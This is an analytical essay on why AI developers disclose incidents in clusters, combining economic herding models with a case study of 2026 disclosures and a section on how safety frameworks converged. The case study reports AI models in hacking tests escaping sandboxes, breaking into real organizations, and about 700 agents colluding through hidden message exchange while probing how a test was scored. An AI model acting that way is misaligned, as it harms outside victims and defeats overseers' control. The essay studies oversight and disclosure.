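With these costs, a company will disclose first if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%, and will disclose after a rival does if it thinks the chance is above 25%. A rival's disclosure therefore changes the decision only for companies that put the chance between 25% and 50%. Companies that put it below 25% because their incident is well hidden stay silent either way.

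Two companies that each face a 30% chance of exposure could both stay silent because neither wants to go first, or both disclose because neither would gain by staying silent. Either outcome is stable. A third company whose incident is about to leak could move them from silence to disclosure, even if it has no special knowledge or prestige.

One company's disclosure can also make silence riskier for another, by prompting reporters, contractors and possible victims to look for similar cases. If the second company's chance of exposure rose from 30% to 55%, its expected loss from silence would rise to 11, and it would disclose even if the loss from admitting the incident were still 10. Outsiders would see the same sequence of events whether the company disclosed because admission had become less damaging or because silence had become riskier.

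Investors may think less of a silent company after a rival's incident, even if the company has done nothing wrong. North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Companies May Be Wise to Share Cybersecurity Efforts* describes an experiment in which 120 nonprofessional investors judged a fictional company before and after learning that a peer had suffered a security breach. Some saw the breach as an advantage for the company, but on average the investors found the company less attractive afterwards. Its appeal fell least when it described its own security program both before and after the breach. Describing a security program is much easier than admitting an incident, so the experiment supports the idea that silence does a company more harm after a peer's incident, but it doesn't show that admitting an incident of its own does less.

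A company may be waiting for public news about its market rather than for another company to disclose. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) modelled managers who know that such news is coming. A manager who discloses beforehand gives up the chance that good public news will lift the share price further. Bad news removes that chance, and the company's own information may then look better than what investors fear. Bad market news therefore sets off a cluster of negative announcements, while good news slows disclosure. In the model, companies may also disclose nothing in the period just before the public news. Their later disclosures would look like imitation, even though each company had been waiting for the same news.

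### Why silence might not last

An older argument in economics suggests that companies shouldn't be able to delay disclosure. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) reasoned that investors will suspect the worst of a company that says nothing, so every company whose news is better than that will disclose it. This process is called unraveling.

Suppose five companies have each had an incident, with damage of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Outsiders know that all five had one but not how bad each was, so they assume that a silent company has the average damage, 30. The companies with 10 and 20 disclose to show that their damage was below average. The average of the other three is 40, so the company with 30 discloses. The average then rises to 45, and the company with 40 discloses too. Only the company with 50 is still silent, so everyone knows it had the worst incident.

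The argument requires disclosures to be truthful and cost nothing, and outsiders to know that each company has something to disclose. Dye (1985) argued that some companies can stay silent if outsiders don't know this. Suppose the example also includes five companies that have had no incident and can't prove it. Outsiders know that half of the ten had an incident, but not which ones. The average damage across the ten is now 15, so only the company with damage of 10 gains by disclosing. The average for the remaining nine is then 15.6, so the company with damage of 20 prefers to stay silent. Unraveling stops after one disclosure, and outsiders can't tell the four silent companies that had incidents from the five that had none.

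A rival's disclosure can weaken this protection. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) gives the example of Citibank, which reported how much of its Third World lending was in default. Other banks then made similar announcements. In Brown's account of the model, investors take one company's disclosure as a sign that others in the industry have received the same kind of information. In the numerical example, outsiders gave a silent company a 44% chance of having had an incident, with average damage of 35 if it had. If the first disclosure raises their estimate to 80%, they expect damage of 28, and the company whose incident did damage of 20 now gains by disclosing. As more companies disclose, investors become less likely to believe that the silent ones have no news.

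Good news can have the opposite effect. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter (2003), whose work Brown also describes, found that when companies are in similar circumstances, one company's favourable disclosure improves investors' opinion of all of them, so the others can benefit without publishing anything. If one AI developer searched its records and reported finding nothing serious, its rivals might feel less pressure to search their own.

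*Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) describes how American streetcar companies gradually began to disclose their earnings in the 1890s, after a new quarterly newspaper supplement offered to publish them. A quarter of the companies withheld their earnings from the first issue, but almost all of these disclosed within the next couple of issues, starting with the better-performing ones. That order fits unraveling more closely than imitation, though the dates alone could suggest that the latecomers were following a fashion.

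### What happened in other industries

A company's forecast of its spending on buildings and equipment can reveal its plans to competitors, so it might prefer to wait until others have published theirs. In one of the most detailed tests of herding in voluntary disclosure, Brown followed 1,981 US companies over eight quarters, from late 1999 to the third quarter of 2001, and collected 742 such forecasts from 354 of them. The Robert H. Smith School of Business mentions three airlines that released their spending plans within two days of one another in July 2001.

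Brown used a duration model, which estimates how likely a company is to publish in each week, given that it hasn't done so yet. When the share of companies in its industry that had already published was one percentage point higher, a company's rate of publishing was 5.76% higher. This increase is relative, so a company with a 1% chance of publishing in a given week would instead have a chance of about 1.06%. The effect compounds, so a rise of ten percentage points in the share would increase the rate by about 75%.

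Companies were also more likely to publish after peers had given precise forecasts, as we would expect if they were learning from those peers. Companies with weaker reputations followed their peers more, which fits the reputational motive. Companies led by younger chief executives also followed their peers more, although how long the chief executive had been in the job made no difference.

Common causes certainly affected companies' forecasts in those years. The number of forecasts rose from 236 for 2000 to 506 for 2001, as a new US disclosure rule took effect and the economy slowed. The association with peers remained when Brown allowed for the rule and for differences between quarters and between industries. Brown accepts that some unobserved factor could still have led companies to publish in parallel, which is the reflection problem again. The association was absent for a company's second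 forecast, though present for the first and for later ones.

Seo found that peers had more influence on companies that depended more on outside financing. This is relevant to AI developers that need to raise large sums from investors, because they have more to lose if investors compare their silence with a rival's openness.

It is less clear which peers companies follow. *Organizational Herding in Advertising Spending Disclosures* examined whether US companies reported their advertising spending after a 1994 rule change made doing so voluntary. Using partly overlapping groups of competitors, the researchers found that companies followed similar peers more than industry leaders. Leary and Roberts had found that smaller companies followed larger ones in financing decisions. The difference may arise because advertising figures are competitively sensitive, so a company with the same rivals provides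 the most useful example.

A rival's bad news can also change what a company does without changing what it publishes. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance: Evidence from Data Breaches*, found that after data breaches at their peers, companies that had not been breached had fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls and were more likely to have a cybersecurity expert among their top managers. Anthropic responded in a similar way when it searched its old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. The search came before any decision about publishing, and a study of disclosures alone would not have counted it.

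### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

An informational cascade is a less likely explanation for large AI developers' disclosures than motives that need only one peer, because there are fewer than ten such developers. If each company's private information is right 70% of the time and companies can't see when others decide not to disclose, a company in a group of ten should see four disclosures before it ignores its own information. Meta had seen only two when it disclosed in August 2026. Banerjee points out that Scharfstein and Stein's reputational herding can arise with two people, and in the third model a single rival's admission is enough to change the costs. But these thresholds depend on the assumptions, and a leader much better informed than the others could start a cascade alone.

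AI developers can also learn more from one another than the cascade models allow. People in those models see others' choices but not their reasons or results. A company that waits a week after a rival's disclosure can read the rival's explanation and see how customers, reporters and regulators react. Birch, in the earlier example, changed its mind for this reason. This extra information makes waiting more valuable than it is in the models, and makes the follower less likely to copy a mistake.

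Estimates from larger industries are harder to apply to AI developers. In Brown's data, an average of only 9% of a company's peers had already published a forecast. If one of a company's eight rivals discloses, that share rises from zero to 12.5%, which on Brown's figures would double the rate at which the others disclose. This extrapolates from a different kind of announcement, in industries that were on average much larger. The findings on who herds are also mixed. Brown found more herding in highly competitive industries and among high-technology companies, which suggests a strong effect for AI developers, but less among companies with good reputations. Where the leading developers are one another's closest competitors, following leaders is much the same as following similar peers, though the distinction could matter for smaller developers choosing whom to follow.

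A small field also makes the kind of silence Dye describes harder to maintain. Reporters can ask each of eight companies whether it has had a similar incident. A false denial is risky, and a refusal to answer attracts suspicion. But a company that has never searched its test records can truthfully say it knows of no incident, so the pressure to answer may give some companies a reason not to search.

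## The test incidents disclosed between July and September 2026

Anthropic was in that position until July 23, 2026, although it had run cybersecurity tests on its models since February 2025. It started searching after two announcements from other companies, the first from the victim of an attack.

### The order of events

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name the model that powered the agent, because the company didn't know which it was. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement and worked out much of what happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

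Three days later, a security alert at OpenAI led staff to unusual activity by the company's own models, which were taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. On July 20, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face's announcement, and it admitted responsibility on July 21. The delay was one day counted from that connection, or about eight weeks counted from late May, when an OpenAI team first saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the earlier signs were.

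Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's post. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents. On July 27, Anthropic notified the affected organizations, except one it could not reach. It also told Irregular, the testing company whose exercises the models had been attempting. It published its account on July 30.

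AISI found its incident through its own security monitoring, which flagged unusual data transfers on July 28 from a test that had begun three days earlier. The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on August 3 and published its report the next day.

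On August 4, OpenAI (2026) posted its own account, which described its model's two actions in AISI's test and a case it had learned about from Irregular on July 29, in which one of its models broke into a real website during an exercise. A day later, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that a Meta model had done something similar, also in a test with Irregular. Meta then confirmed the story to reporters, including those at Fortune (2026).

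| Public on | What became public | Who made it public first | Time since they found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An unidentified AI agent broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Days |
| July 21 | OpenAI's models were behind that intrusion | OpenAI | 1 day |
| July 30 | Claude models broke into three organizations | Anthropic | 6 days |
| August 4 | Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people in AISI's test | AISI, the tester | 7 days |
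| August 4 | An OpenAI model broke into a website in an Irregular test | OpenAI | 6 days |
| August 5 | A Meta model broke into another company in an Irregular test | The Information, a news site | Unknown for Meta |
| September | A fourth Claude incident, from January | Anthropic | Not stated |

Three of the delays are six or seven days. All three organizations had much the same work to do in that week. They had to confirm what had happened, stop the tests and make sure the affected parties knew, so the similar delays may not reflect a norm spreading through the industry.

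### How one search led to another

Anthropic says it searched for incidents because of OpenAI's post, and the dates fit. It probably did find them when it says it did. A company that had known about its incidents for months and waited for a rival to disclose first would have to falsify its internal dates to give the same explanation. In its post, Anthropic also said it was discussing an outside review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, with access to all the transcripts. Inviting that review would be a large risk for a company that had falsified its dates.

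OpenAI's post gave Anthropic a reason to doubt its assumption that its test machines weren't connected to the internet. Anthropic's staff also learned from the post what to look for in the transcripts.

Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had got out through the same testing environment. OpenAI's disclosure of one incident therefore probably helped uncover a second one of its own within eight days, through a rival and a contractor they shared. The dated notices show the direction of influence from one company to the next, which researchers who study securities filings can seldom trace.

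Anthropic's disclosure partly fits the definition of imitation used so far, since it would not have come when it did without OpenAI's. But it was the opposite of an informational cascade, in which companies stop using their own information. After seeing what OpenAI had done, Anthropic went through information it already had but had never read.

Anthropic also urged other developers to run similar reviews. The appeal's effect is hard to measure because the organizations most likely to respond already had other reasons to run them. On July 28, two days before the appeal, OpenAI had reported that it was reviewing its models' wider activity and had found a few outside accounts that models had entered during other tests. AISI announced an audit of its past tests on August 4, but it had just discovered an incident and would probably have checked for more anyway.

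AISI's case also shows that part of the cluster would have formed without any prompting. Its monitoring caught the activity during a test, without a search of old records. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it described both choices as common practice. It admitted that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. Other testers who used the same method with the same generation of models were running the same risk at the same time, so any incidents they had would share a cause with AISI's.

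### One contractor and three clients

Irregular, a startup in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks for AI models to attack, so that developers can judge how dangerous a model is before releasing it. It runs thousands of simulations or more for each model release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. In the exercises that went wrong, Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the models to have no internet access, and the models were told they had none. One exercise featured a fictional company that shared its name with a real website, and models from different developers attacked the real site.

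According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, all the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue, which one customer had made public on July 30 and which came from a single test scenario. Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this, because it described three scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

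Accounts of what went wrong also differ. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the environments had internet access for realism, and that the companies had never fully agreed on how to run such tests. If the source is right, the cause was partly how developers and contractors work together, and other contractors could have the same problem.

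The shared contractor explains why three rivals had such similar accidents, but it explains the timing of the disclosures less well. Anthropic later found that the opening had already led to an incident in January, so about six months passed without a disclosure. Three companies then reported cases within a week of each other, after somebody searched for them in late July.

The incidents were also rare enough to go unnoticed without a search. Irregular said they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, although not all of those runs were Irregular's. A developer that read a few hundred transcripts after each test would almost certainly have missed them.

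Irregular openly influenced the timing of only one disclosure, its own. It wrote that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. This is coordination between a supplier and its clients, but someone who saw only the publication dates could easily mistake it for herding and conclude that a hesitant company had come forward after three others had made it safe.

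### Was anyone waiting for a cheaper moment?

If admitting an incident hurts a company less once a rival has admitted one, companies that already know about an incident should disclose it soon after the first disclosure. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, because it found its three incidents after OpenAI's post. OpenAI's second post, which came six days after Irregular's call, doesn't fit it either.

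Meta might have been waiting to disclose the incident, but its public statement did not say when it had learned of it. If Irregular told Meta on the same day it told OpenAI, Meta had known for about a week when The Information published its story, and may have been preparing an announcement. If Meta had known since the spring, its silence would look much more like waiting.

Meta confirmed its incident only after a news story reported it. Anthropic had named Irregular on July 30, and after that reporters could ask any of Irregular's clients whether it had a similar case. People who knew about Meta's were evidently willing to talk. The risk of exposure was therefore rising in the same week that other companies' admissions may have been making an admission by Meta less damaging. Either change could have led Meta to confirm the story, but exposure is the better explanation because the story came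 first.

Disclosing later had advantages. Anthropic could end its post with a comparison that OpenAI had been unable to make, listing four differences between the two companies' cases. One was that Anthropic's models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited a previously unknown flaw. By the time Meta disclosed its case, such incidents were much less novel, and Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, introduced the news with "Stop me if you've heard this one before".

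Politicians can react to repetition in the opposite way, because an industry-wide problem gives them a better reason to regulate. In an August 7 letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treated the three companies' cases as "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" and as grounds for federal rules.

A disclosure can also benefit a company. OpenAI's July 21 post described the intrusion as showing "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. The invitation is weak evidence that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion for this benefit, because by then it had little hope of keeping the matter quiet. But it does mean that such an admission may harm a company less than the embarrassment suggests, regardless of what rivals have done.

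### Pressure from victims, reporters and politicians

By July 20, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, hired forensic specialists and reported it to law enforcement. Silence would have been dangerous for OpenAI, because any of them might have traced the attack to its models. OpenAI's rivals therefore could not conclude from its disclosure that it had privately judged disclosure to be safe, which complicates the view that OpenAI started a cascade that summer.

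The labs did have one example of a more voluntary disclosure. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate incident on July 20, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub. No victim seems to have disclosed that incident first.

Pressure had a clearer effect on how much OpenAI published. On July 23, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the intrusion. By the next day other AI executives were demanding an explanation, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. It added short updates on July 28 and 29. OpenAI published the full 37-page report on August 26.

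Anthropic was preparing its own post during this time. In it, Anthropic gave internal dates and the number of runs, described each incident separately and promised to release a transcript within a week. Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI's experience that publishing few details leads to demands for more. It may also have had less to investigate, since its incidents involved six runs by single agents, while OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents working together.

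Meta published much less. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". If Meta was imitating its rivals, it followed them in admitting an incident but not in giving details.

In her letter, Blunt Rochester asked Meta 18 questions and requested answers by September 7. She wanted a timeline with exact times, the model's full instructions, complete transcripts and the approval process for running models with reduced safeguards. The letter came too late to explain any of the disclosures up to August 5, but it could affect later ones. She asked whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorized access to outside systems and, if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. It is harder to keep an old incident private when a company has to answer that question from a senator in writing.

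Legal duties explain little of this sequence, because no AI-specific law required the companies to publish their posts. The companies notified the affected organizations or had Irregular do so, which may have made secrecy less practical. By July 27, Anthropic had shared its findings with Irregular and two of the three organizations its models had broken into, so it could no longer be sure the findings would stay private.

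### Developers that reported nothing

Blunt Rochester's letter listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Google or xAI, as the developers with publicly confirmed attacks of this kind. Google's absence raises more questions because Irregular's website names Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported in early August that Irregular had refused to say whether clients other than the known three had the same problem.

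If "all relevant customers", in the words of Irregular's later post, had commented publicly by the time it appeared, no unnamed client had an incident left to report. But Irregular decided which customers were relevant, and it never gave a total number of incidents. Google may have had no incident, or one that Irregular's audit had not yet found. There is no comparable evidence about xAI. Its absence from the list could have any of the explanations given for Elm's silence in the earlier example, including that it never searched for incidents.

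The Chinese developer Moonshot AI is a different case, because an outsider reported on its model. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, the American research firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment built by AISI. Engadget reported in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that the model did not go on to break into anyone else's systems. Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available for free, which lets outsiders test a model without a contract that limits what they publish.

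The Kimi K3 announcement therefore does not show whether Moonshot follows its rivals. It is also another case in which someone other than the developer disclosed the incident first. A victim revealed the attack on Hugging Face, a government tester revealed the actions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a news site revealed Meta's incident. Influence among developers can explain only the disclosures that they were free to withhold. In the summer of 2026, those were mainly Anthropic's, along with OpenAI's report on its Irregular case and OpenAI's earlier post about GitHub.

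### How outside reviews spread

Outside reviews spread even faster than the disclosures, with three organizations turning to METR within a week. OpenAI announced on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would examine its models' behavior in the Hugging Face intrusion. The next day, Anthropic mentioned its talks with METR. On August 4, AISI said that it also intended to work with METR.

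Three investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's first post had said the models were after the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

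OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which left out earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

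OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Other companies were watching, and a reviewer that depends on invitations has a reason to make the first review tolerable for the company being reviewed.

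Anthropic may have taken the idea of a METR review from OpenAI, but it agreed to broader terms. According to a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September, METR has eight weeks for its review, and the two can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information.

It may not have taken the idea either. The two announcements came a day apart, so one company had little time to see the other's choice and open its own talks, unless they or METR had spoken privately. METR is also an obvious choice for this work. It had recorded 44 cases of misbehaving agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and wanted independent researchers to lead or check investigations of the worst ones. A reviewer that asks several companies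 for the same thing is a common cause of their choices, as is a contractor that supplies them with the same test.

Anthropic's review led to another disclosure before METR had reported anything. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the first search had missed. That search had used AI agents to find the relevant records quickly. The missed transcripts came from runs that also had internet access, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It too had happened in a test that Irregular built.

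Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. After closer study, Anthropic revised its first explanation of the models' behavior.

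The number of incidents a developer discloses depends partly on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it searched more thoroughly, and the fourth incident was older than the other three. A developer that stopped after one quick search would have reported a lower number, with no way of knowing it was wrong. Anthropic has since said that it will set criteria for what it publishes outside system cards about its models' behavior, and when. If it keeps to them, its later disclosures will depend less on what other companies have announced.

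### Consequences in the first weeks

After the incidents, OpenAI locked away the model most responsible, delayed some of its main training runs, and restricted its research systems, which slowed its work. A company that fixed the same problems in secret would have faced most of these setbacks too. The harm from disclosure itself comes from how other people act on what they learn.

For Meta, this began with Blunt Rochester's letter, two days after the company confirmed its case. The companies also exposed themselves to legal claims, because a published account of how a company's model entered someone else's database is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue over it. The Record noted that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. It asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any affected organization was considering legal action and whether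 law enforcement had been in touch, but none of them answered.

Some of the blame went to Irregular, which all three developers had named. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) said the incidents had put a spotlight on the startup. When Irregular published its own findings later in August, security specialists criticised it for not giving dates or the number of incidents. Woodward complained that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the findings.

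The Record contrasted Irregular's post with AISI's report, which named the models, counted their actions and said when staff had detected them. AISI had no commercial product to protect, so it could probably be more open than a company whose business depends on developers' trust. But an AI company deciding how to report its next incident would have seen that both organizations had admitted to losing control of a test, and that Irregular, which gave fewer details, got the worse reception.

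## Why safety policies come to look alike

AI companies may have only days to decide how to report an incident, but they can spend months on a safety framework. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks with many of the same parts. Herding models explain single decisions, such as whether to disclose, so they are less helpful for understanding frameworks, which contain dozens of commitments that companies revise over several years. Sociologists have studied this slower kind of convergence since the 1970s.

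### Three pressures on organizations

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so similar, even without evidence that their shared practices work better. They called the process institutional isomorphism and attributed it to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure.

Coercive pressure comes from governments, large customers and other organizations that a company depends on, and from what society expects of the company. This pressure can be a law or a request that would be awkward to refuse. DiMaggio and Powell expected more of it where organizations rely on a single source of money or other support, or deal often with the state.

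Mimetic pressure leads an organization to copy others that seem successful or respectable. DiMaggio and Powell expected this to happen when nobody is sure which methods work or what the goal is. They also thought organizations would become alike faster if they had few models to choose from. In herding, a company treats a rival's choice as information, but under mimetic pressure it might adopt a practice simply because responsible companies seem to follow it.

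Normative pressure comes from professions. People who have similar training, belong to the same associations and move among the same employers tend to agree on the proper way to do a job. The pressure should be stronger where organizations hire by academic credentials and their managers are active in professional bodies.

Only mimetic pressure is imitation in the sense used so far, while coercive and normative pressure are shared causes. DiMaggio and Powell warned that the pressures are often hard to separate in practice.

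Corporate environmental reports are a useful precedent because they were also largely voluntary at first and hard for outsiders to check. In *Intra-industry Imitation in Corporate Environmental Reporting*, Aerts, Cormier and Magnan (2006) studied companies in Canada, France and Germany and found that they tended to imitate what others in their industry had already reported.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt some formal structures mainly for legitimacy. A structure that society considers proper attracts support whether or not it improves the work. If it interferes with the work, the organization can keep it officially but work as before, which is called decoupling. For example, a hospital that counts patients treated rather than patients cured can show that it follows proper procedures whatever the results. Two AI companies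 could likewise have nearly identical safety frameworks but make release decisions very differently.

### From one framework to twelve

The evaluator METR introduced the idea of these safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind on May 17, 2024. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collects and dates every public version.

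Days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Four more joined afterwards. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and the American startup Magic published theirs within two months. The other seven companies to publish a first framework were Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA, and all did so between February 3 and 17, 2025.

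The deadline is the best explanation for that burst. If the seven companies had only been copying Anthropic, they would have had no reason to wait almost 17 months and then all publish in the same fortnight. The promise was voluntary, but breaking it would have been embarrassing, so the pressure was coercive in DiMaggio and Powell's broad sense. It was also fairly weak, since eight of the twenty companies that had made the promise were still missing from METR's list in December 2025.

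The deadline explains the policies' timing better than their content. At Seoul, the companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, describe their safeguards and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds. Governments were therefore asking the whole industry to adopt a design that Anthropic had already been trying out in its own framework for eight months.

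Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had hoped for this, and describes good risk governance as "exportable". But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, credits the original proposal to METR, a nonprofit, and does not mention Anthropic. OpenAI may prefer to credit a nonprofit over a rival. If its account is accurate, though, the two companies' policies may be similar because both companies took METR's advice.

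### Where the shared elements came from

METR identified nine elements that the twelve frameworks often had in common. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine.

| Element | Frameworks with it | In the Seoul commitments? | Likeliest reasons for the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Yes | Mimetic and normative pressure at first, then coercive |
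| Security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) | 11 | Yes | Coercive pressure, plus every company's wish to prevent theft |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Yes | Coercive pressure, plus ordinary business reasons |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Yes | Weak coercive pressure |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | Weak coercive pressure |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | No | Normative pressure from professional testers |
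| When and how often to test | 9 | Yes | Mimetic pressure, judging by the intervals chosen |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | Yes | Coercive pressure, though the element is very broad |
| A process for updates | 12 | Partly | Too general to tell |

The laws that now require frameworks explain little of what this table shows. All twelve frameworks predated the signing of California's SB 53 in September 2025, and ten predated the final version of the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies could read drafts of both, but the frameworks' main elements were older than the drafts.

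Many of these similarities are also weak evidence of pressure. Almost any sensible policy for a dangerous technology would cover security and updates, so it is more useful to compare details that a company could easily have chosen differently.

The best example is how often labs promise to test their models. In its first framework, Anthropic promised tests every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) rose fourfold. OpenAI chose a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold rise along with tests every three months. One month after DeepMind, Naver announced that it would test every quarter, or sooner "when performance is seen to have increased six times", according to the text that Zhu reproduces.

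Naver probably took the number six from DeepMind, since nothing about the technology makes six the correct number. It may also have misunderstood what it copied, because six times the computing power doesn't make a model perform six times better. OpenAI and DeepMind seem to have borrowed the method but chosen their own numbers.

The definitions of biological risk are harder to interpret. Anthropic worried about people with "basic technical backgrounds" and OpenAI about novices with "a basic relevant technical background", while Microsoft classed people with a scientific or technical education as medium-skilled. Anthropic and OpenAI may have used similar wording because they read each other's drafts or final texts, or because they consulted the same biosecurity experts.

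A small group of specialists has helped write both the frameworks and the rules about them, which is good evidence of normative pressure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that any company can copy without asking permission, with a key showing which passages derive from the EU Code and which from SB 53. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a simpler version for developers with less advanced models. Markus Anderljung, who leads research at GovAI, is listed as a vice-chair in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and co-wrote a rubric for grading companies' frameworks. Holden Karnofsky described such policies as "if-then commitments" in a 2024 think-tank report and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. A company could absorb these specialists' ideas without reading a rival's framework.

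### How laws changed the wording

Since 2025, companies have had stronger reasons to use the same words. Under SB 53, the largest developers must also comply with their published frameworks and review them at least once a year, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

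Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In the current version, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. Zhu found that this passage follows the statute almost word for word, except that the statute does not require a changelog. On December 30, xAI renamed its Risk Management Framework the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is close to the statute's term, "frontier AI framework".

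OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the EU Code and California's SB 53. It uses the EU Code's wording, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and adds autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. That list also appears in the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. Another company working from the same rules could write almost the same definition without having seen OpenAI's.

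The EU Code also lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include manipulation among its three types of dangerous capability, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it. Yet both companies cover it in their compliance documents, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and Anthropic calls its risk levels "nascent". Regulation explains this similarity better than copying does, since neither company seems to have wanted the category for its own purposes.

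Copying is a more plausible explanation for why each company has two documents. SB 53 doesn't require a company to separate its legal obligations from its voluntary policy. Anthropic did this in December 2025, keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the voluntary part. Five months later, OpenAI (2026) did much the same, keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. But the companies also shared a legal reason to do this, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Any careful lawyer might advise keeping ambitious promises in a different document.

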